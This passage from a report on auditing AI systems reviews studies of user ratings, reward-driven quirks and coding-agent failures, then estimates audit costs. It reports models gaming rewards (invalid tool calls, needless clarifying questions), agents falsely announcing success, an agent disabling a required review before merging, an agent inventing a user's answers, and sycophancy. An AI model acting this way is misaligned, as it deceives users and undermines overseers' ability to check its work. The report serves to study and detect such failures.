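Later research on Anthropic's Claude supports the suspicion that users' ratings can reward harmful answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases of even the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

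The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and the pattern was consistent across subjects. When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, the ratings seemed to depend on whether the user had noticed. People who had sent AI-written messages often expressed regret and as a group gave fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, while people who had adopted false beliefs gave more.

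Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer, so Sharma and colleagues cannot show that people preferred the harmful part. But the results show that a high approval rate is weak evidence that such harm is absent.

An approval rate can also hide a rare fault that users dislike, as Petri's average scores hid sabotage. A small A/B test would probably miss a fault that turns one thumbs-up in 1,000 into a thumbs-down.

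### How OpenAI traced the goblins

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins took months to trace, although it was much easier to measure than sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the company to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem especially alarming at the time.

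Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions, on average, as other responses.

The company then used its coding agent, Codex, to find out what had rewarded mentions of goblins and gremlins, by comparing training outputs that contained them with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs that mentioned the creatures.

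The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, so it did not explain why goblins also appeared in other responses. OpenAI therefore tracked the habit during training with and without those instructions, and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Reusing the model's outputs as examples for further training could then spread the habit. A search of such examples for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

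OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause of the goblin mentions, so the company had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress them.

Investigators could trace live responses back to a specific reward because the word "goblin" is easy to search for. A tendency to agree with users is harder to trace because no single word identifies it and each instance can look like ordinary politeness.

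### Training on live feedback

Cursor goes further than OpenAI did with GPT-4o by continuously turning users' reactions into rewards. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains its Composer model on real sessions. About every five hours, it releases a version, collects users' reactions, updates the model and tests it for regressions. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

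Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Training therefore made ordinary failures less likely but didn't discourage invalid calls, so invalid calls could replace those failures. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

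The second trick looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. For example, if a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one loses 1 point and a question earns nothing, an edit with a 30% chance of being good scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average. Asking a question then scores higher, even when the request is clear. Cursor could not simply penalise questions, since some requests are ambiguous. Its monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and the company changed the reward to stabilise the edit rate.

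Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live training, because a simulated grader just records a higher score, whereas real users want their work done. Each attempted hack then becomes something like a bug report. They add that the reward must capture what users want. Their argument is plausible for hacks that annoy people, but live training would not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery, which users in the A/B test seemed to like.

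One of Cursor's measures, whether an edit stays in the code, also depends on how carefully people check the work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a public collection of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who agreed to share them. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user saved to the project, a practice called vibe coding. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 55.9% when they and the agent both contributed.

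By that measure, the agents did better at vibe coding. But a security scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded work and 0.15 in shared work. Baumann and colleagues say users may have kept a larger share of the vibe-coded work either because it suited them better or because they checked it less. The flaws make the second explanation more plausible, although people may also choose vibe coding for different kinds of project. Users objected about equally often in both kinds of session, so they weren't accepting everything, but they could have objected to visible problems, such as a misplaced button, without reading the code.

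### Counting objections

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of failures in real coding sessions. The researchers used an AI model to search 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, for breakdowns between developers and agents. They counted a breakdown only if the developer corrected the agent or pushed back.

The study found 16,118 such episodes. In 22.58% of them, or about 3,640, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. In one case, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a feature was fully working. The agent reported that all ten tasks were complete, but when the developer tried to add an IP address, the program failed because a database column was missing. The study would not have recorded this episode if the developer had trusted the report or tried something else first.

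The discarded cases give a rough idea of how much the rule excludes. A second AI check rejected 13,778 of the 29,896 episodes from the first search, about 5,350 of them because the developer had shown no sign of objecting. Many of this last group were probably harmless, since the AI had often flagged behaviour that broke its own expectations rather than the developer's. But the check did not establish that the work was good, so some may have been unnoticed failures.

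Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine and found that the search had missed few others. These results cover only episodes with a visible objection. The same restriction affects the study's finding that 91.49% of visibly resolved problems were fixed after the developer pushed back. Agents may often correct mistakes before anyone complains, but the data would not include those cases.

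Counting only the episodes that users catch also makes trends hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues found that episodes became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, while misreporting made up a growing share of them. If agents made 100 false claims of success and users checked half of them, the study would count 50. If users grew more trusting and checked only a quarter, the count would fall to 25 even though the agents had not improved.

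### Comparing claims with evidence

In August 2026 the research group Transluce published a study that used AI judges, rather than objections, to look for overselling and monitor evasion in 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own work. Overselling means giving the user a better impression of the work than the transcript supports, such as reporting that tests passed when the agent never ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's own work without permission, for example by skipping a required review.

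The researchers developed a rubric for each behaviour in stages:

1. They gave Claude Fable a plain description of the behaviour, annotated transcripts and examples of other rubrics. It drafted a definition, a procedure and worked examples, which the researchers revised.
2. They tried the rubric on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read cases that the judge had called severe and compared its verdicts with a small set that people had labelled.
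3. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best case against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and changed the rubric again.

Transluce found severe evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%, figures that Baumann and colleagues also report. A case counted as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. Claude Opus 5 was the final judge.

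Most of this checking was for false alarms among the severe cases, so it provides much less evidence about how many severe cases the judge missed. The rates also can't be used to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

Two of the rubric's examples show how this method differs from counting objections. In the first, a project required an approving review before anyone could merge new code. The agent told the user "Merging now", switched off the requirement, merged its code and switched the requirement back on. The code then went live automatically. A study based on counting objections would have missed this unless the user happened to notice.

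In the second case, an agent had to ask a user about a product's design, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented answers and saved them as the user's decisions. The user asked where these decisions had come from, so both methods could have caught this case.

Transluce's percentages cannot be compared directly with those of Tang and colleagues, because Transluce counted sessions with severe misconduct, while Tang and colleagues classified episodes of any severity. But both studies used sessions from SWE-chat, so researchers could count how many of the severe cases Transluce found there drew an objection. That would give a direct estimate of how many severe cases a search for complaints misses.

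### Anthropic's reviews of live use

Developers can run similar judges on their own traffic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) randomly sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. An AI classifier found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives, and judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. In a typical example, Claude agreed that someone's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

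Objections meant something different here than in the coding studies. Claude often gave in when users pushed back, so it was sycophantic in 18% of those conversations, compared with 9% of the others. A developer who treated every objection as a sign of a bad answer could therefore train the model to abandon good answers.

Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations for training its next models. It then tested those models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models, so it cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

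User reports can also reveal faults that have nothing to do with training. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in spring 2026:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 | The tool seemed less intelligent to users |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | A bug kept deleting it, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
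| Instructions to write less | April 16 | April 20 | Coding quality fell |

The bug had passed human and AI code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and internal use. Employees missed it partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most of their sessions. The company now wants more staff to use exactly the same version as the public.

The instructions to write less had also gone through weeks of internal testing without any drop in scores. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. That test could have caught the fault before launch, but nobody had run it. The first complaints helped little because they were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

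### Privacy, unknown answers and satisfied users

Privacy rules limit how far a developer can investigate such reports. The blog post *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's explanation of an earlier series of bugs, from August and September 2025. Anthropic's tests had missed the problems users described, and its engineers had limited access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. These limits protected users but kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

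AI classifiers can review conversations that employees are not allowed to read, but that restriction also limits how well people can check the classifiers. For the study of personal guidance, Anthropic checked a small number of verdicts by hand, using only conversations that users had permitted it to review. The classifier may be more or less accurate on other conversations. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they usually could not tell whether someone had acted on the advice or later regretted it.

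Even with full access, a reviewer often has no correct answer to compare with. A reviewer who doubts a pass on a benchmark can write a new test. But when a person asks an AI whether to leave a partner, the transcript contains only one side of the story, so the reviewer may not be able to tell whether an AI that agrees with the person is right or is flattering them. Sharma and colleagues noticed that the AI grader in one of their experiments sometimes gave different verdicts on answers that had no apparent difference.

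Failures that leave the user satisfied are the hardest to find. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many AI-written changes that had passed their tests, but most users of coding agents have no maintainer to review the work. If developers study only the conversations that people submit, they will mostly see faults that somebody noticed. They could ask a random sample of users for permission to review a recent session, then have an expert check the result and contact the user again some weeks later. Those who refused might differ from those who agreed, but the sample would include users who had seen no reason to complain.

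## What do these audits cost, and where should a limited budget go?

Having experts recheck users' sessions takes time and money, as do most other audits of successes. The costs fall into five groups:

- Reviewer time: people read transcripts, confirm flags and label the known cases that they use to test a monitor.
- Computing: monitors and AI red teams use paid model time, and every retest means running the model again.
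- Delay: a training run or a release may have to wait for the result.
- Honest work wrongly flagged: someone has to clear it, or a valid success goes uncounted.
- Loss of trust: people who feel suspected may put in less effort.

### The cost of reviewing flags

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 passes, of which 2% are false. A monitor catches 90% of the false passes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It flags 180 of the 200 false passes and 490 of the 9,800 genuine ones, or 670 in all. If a person needs 20 minutes to check each flag, the review takes 223 hours, or 1.2 hours for each false pass found. Checking all 10,000 passes would take 3,333 hours, or 16.7 hours for each false pass.

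The second column of figures shows what happens if false passes are ten times rarer:

| | 2% of passes are false | 0.2% of passes are false |
|---|---|---|
| False passes flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Honest passes flagged | 490 | 499 |
| Hours to review the flags | 223 | 172 |
| Hours per false pass found | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| Hours per false pass if people read everything | 16.7 | 167 |

The monitor finds a tenth as many false passes, but the review takes only 23% less time because most of the flags were already false alarms. When false passes are rare, the time needed to find one depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Halving that rate to 2.5% would cut this time from 9.6 hours to 5.0.

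A better monitor can therefore pay for itself. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) compared a Gemini model with a small model as monitors, using identical inputs from the same saved runs. Gemini was better at telling reward hacking from honest failure. It could also do the underlying task in nine of ten attempts, while the small model managed two. In the example with 2% false passes, a monitor with half the false-alarm rate would save 82 hours of review. At an extra 20 cents per transcript, or $2,000 in total, it would be worth buying if a reviewer's time costs more than about $24 an hour.

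The last few false passes also take much longer to find than the average. The monitor missed 20, and finding them by reading all 9,330 unflagged passes would take 3,110 hours, or about 156 hours per false pass.

Twenty minutes per flag is an assumption, and it is realistic for long runs only if the monitor shows the reviewer where to look. The median research transcript in HackBench is more than a million characters long and would take about 11 hours to read in full. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR and other organisations, recommends making the monitor cite the relevant lines. The reviewer can then read a few turns before and after them.

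To choose transcripts without a monitor, they suggest looking for successful runs with suspiciously few steps and for cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. They also suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts to save time. That works for getting to know the data, but it would miss a hack in the middle.

### Published prices and hours

AI audits of benchmark tasks are cheap. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models checked 50 complex biology tasks for under $15, or less than 30 cents a task. The models looked for contradictions among each task's instructions, official solution, grader and software setup. In another benchmark, this method found a grader that checked for drug names although the instructions asked for chemical notation. The auditor built by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues costs about 60 cents a task, or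 $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

Checking the findings by hand costs more than producing them. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues' AI auditor reported major faults in about a quarter of tasks, which would mean roughly 130 tasks in a benchmark of 500. At 20 minutes per task and $90 an hour, checking them would take a person 43 hours and cost about $3,900, more than ten times the price of the AI audit. Skipping this step would be risky, because when the researchers checked 56 major findings by hand, 73% were completely right and 91% were at least partly right.

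Analysing transcripts costs more, and the cost varies more. *Insights Generator* (2026) compared five AI systems that each analysed whole collections of transcripts. The cheapest, a single coding agent, took 15 minutes and cost $5 on average, while the most expensive took 48 minutes and cost $44. Transcript length greatly affected the cost. The most expensive system cost about $17 on one benchmark and $71 on another with longer transcripts.

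In training, even a small price per episode adds up. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates that an AI judge that searches the web would cost $344,064 in search fees alone over 300 training steps, at 3.5 cents per search and 32,768 samples per step. The paper's own method, which uses signals from inside a model, cost about $3,818 in computing. A team that wanted the judge only for monitoring, and not for rewards, could have it read a random 1% of the samples for about $3,400.

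Spending more on computing can improve detection. In one hard test, Stein and colleagues' tool had to find a malicious user's requests among hundreds of harmless ones. It ranked the malicious requests better than chance in 10% of runs at the lowest reasoning setting and in 50% at the highest, which used 13 times as much reasoning. Thirteen runs at the lowest setting would use about the same amount of reasoning as one at the highest and, if the runs were independent, would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but someone would then have to work out which run to believe.

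Figures for human work are harder to find. Each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 received three hours of human review, or 267 hours in total. The blog post *every benchmark is broken* describes a quick follow-up in which Claude Opus 4.5 rated how well the tests covered each task and gave 15 tasks a low rating. The post's author confirmed ten of these findings, rejected two, and lacked the expertise to judge the other three.

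OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 suspect tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Its report gives neither the hours nor the cost. If each review took 20 minutes, the work took about 480 hours.

### What Medicare audits cost hospitals

An auditor's budget doesn't include what the audit costs everyone else. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) measured both costs for Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. In 2011 Medicare directed private firms to look for unnecessary hospital stays. In nearly all of these audits, an algorithm flagged suspicious claims and a nurse or medical coder then read the patient's records, much as people check the flags from an AI monitor. That year, 57% of the manual reviews found no error, 37% found that Medicare had paid too much and 6% that it had paid too little.

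Some regions had much stricter auditors than others, so Shi could compare neighbouring hospitals on either side of a regional boundary. Every dollar Medicare spent on audits saved it $24 to $29. About 90% of the savings came from hospitals admitting fewer patients, and the rest from payments the auditors reclaimed. Shi found no evidence that the fall in admissions harmed patients. Those most exposed to it were no more likely than others to return to a hospital within 30 days.

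For every $1,000 that Medicare saved, hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration. Together, these figures imply that hospitals spent roughly $4 to $6 for each dollar the auditor spent. Most of the hospitals' spending was a one-time jump in 2011, and Shi found that audited hospitals were more likely to adopt software that checks whether a stay is medically necessary. Hospitals still complained, and by 2015 Medicare had paused the programme to consider their objections.

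Auditing a finished model is unlikely to bring a similar return, because audits don't usually deter models. Without deterrence, the Medicare audits would have brought in only about $3 for each dollar spent. The return with deterrence included is more relevant to contractors who build training environments and companies that submit results to leaderboards. Like the hospitals, they might respond to audits by improving their own checks.

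### Whether control reduces effort

Audits can also make people less willing to do more than the minimum. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested a related effect in a game between a "principal", similar to an employer, and an "agent", similar to a worker. The agent starts with 120 units of money and decides how many to give the principal, who receives two units for each one given. Before the agent decides, the principal can set a minimum.

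A minimum could backfire by offending generous agents. Suppose the minimum is 10 units, and each unit an agent gives is worth two to the principal. A selfish agent who would have given nothing now gives 10, so the principal gains 20. A generous agent who would have given 25 takes offence and also gives 10, so the principal loses 30. The minimum then benefits the principal on average only if more than 60% of agents are selfish.

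In the experiment, most agents gave less when the principal controlled them. Most of those who reacted negatively said they saw the control as a sign of distrust.

Later experiments found a weaker effect. *The Hidden Costs of Control: An Unsuccessful Replication Study* (Ploner and Ziegelmeyer, 2007) failed to reproduce one of the main results. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) repeated the game three times with 364 people. Its results largely conflicted with the original, and the hidden costs were mostly small. In an extension with flat pay and 228 people, however, the hidden costs outweighed the benefits of control. A 2012 paper by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, with four repetitions, largely confirmed that hidden costs exist. FORRT's catalogue of replications classifies the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

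The effect is therefore probably real but often small. The game is also only a rough guide to auditing, because a minimum restricts what people can do, whereas an audit checks what they did. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports a related experiment in which the hidden costs were smaller when control followed impersonal rules. That is another reason to audit every record-setting result or to choose cases at random.

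### A decision rule

An audit is worth doing as long as

p × d × H > C,

where p is the chance that the success is false, d is the chance that the audit catches it if so, H is the harm avoided by catching it, and C is the full cost of the audit, including delay.

In the first review example, a 20-minute check at $90 an hour costs $30. A flagged pass has a 27% chance of being false, so if the reader recognises 80% of false passes, checking it is worthwhile when catching a false pass avoids more than about $140 of harm. An unflagged pass has only a 0.2% chance of being false, which raises the threshold to about $17,500.

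A team can estimate p from a random sample and d from tests on known cases. H is often the hardest to estimate, but it is zero if nobody would act on the finding. It can be easier to calculate how large the harm would have to be to justify the check, then judge whether that is plausible. The rule applies to the next check, not to the whole programme, because p and d usually fall after a first check has caught the obvious cases.

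If a team applied the rule to each pass separately, it would almost never select an unflagged one. But the team needs a random sample of unflagged passes to estimate p, so it should still set aside time to audit one. With 250 hours, for example, it could spend 150 on the 450 most suspicious flagged passes and 100 on 300 unflagged passes drawn at random.

For a leaderboard entry, the harm from false passes depends on whether they change the ranking. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, each false pass on a task the model would otherwise have failed adds 0.2 points, so it would take 15 to account for a 3-point lead. An auditor can stop if the flags and random sample suggest about five, but should continue if they suggest 30. An AI review is probably enough for the entry in 50th place, because few people act on its exact score. A lead of half a point isn't worth many hours either, because luck could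 explain it even if every pass is genuine.

The calculation is different for a training environment that a developer will reuse thousands of times. Suppose a red team needs three hours, or $270, to attack the grader. If 20% of environments have an exploit and the red team finds half of them, the attack pays off when a missed exploit would cost more than $2,700, or 54 cents an episode over 5,000 episodes. If a model learns the exploit, the developer may have to roll the model back to an earlier version, which could easily cost more than $2,700.

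A limited budget should go first to graders that many environments share. Wang, Li and colleagues found that most flaws in benchmarks affected either a single task or every task, so fixing one shared flaw can do more than fixing dozens of separate ones. The budget should also cover attacking the benchmarks again after repairs. In the same study, the first round of repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four.

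A release decision can justify a much larger audit. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an important safety result is false, an audit would catch the mistake half the time, and releasing the model based on the false result would do $10 million of harm. The audit is then worth up to $100,000, or about 1,100 hours of work at $90 an hour. But if it delays the release by a week, and each week of delay costs $500,000, the audit costs more than it is worth. The team could avoid the delay by starting the audit earlier, or make the delay less costly by first releasing the model to a small group.

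The harm also depends on whether the developer can undo the release. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, but a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

### The case against heavy auditing

Heavy auditing delays releases, which leaves users worse off if the new model is better or safer than the old one. In the review example, the 223 hours would take one person more than five weeks. More reviewers would finish sooner, but they might apply different standards. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that reviewing transcripts slows its evaluations.

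Audits can also discourage unusual solutions, because honest work is most likely to be flagged by a monitor when it is unusual. Suppose human reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. If 2% of passes are false, the reviewers reject about 25 honest passes and catch up to 180 false ones. If only 0.2% are false, they still reject about 25 honest passes but catch at most 18 false ones, so the audit makes more mistakes than it corrects. In training, a model can also learn from inaccurate penalties to avoid good code. Letting developers appeal verdicts, as Terminal-Bench does, helps with leaderboards but not with training.

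Finally, hours spent auditing successes can't be spent on known failures. In 223 hours, the same people could read 670 failed runs. If half of those revealed a fault worth fixing, as in the example at the start of this report, the team would find 335 faults instead of 180 false passes. To justify auditing successes instead, each false pass would have to matter almost twice as much as an ordinary fault. That is plausible when the passes feed into training or a release decision, but less so for a routine internal test whose scores nobody will use again.
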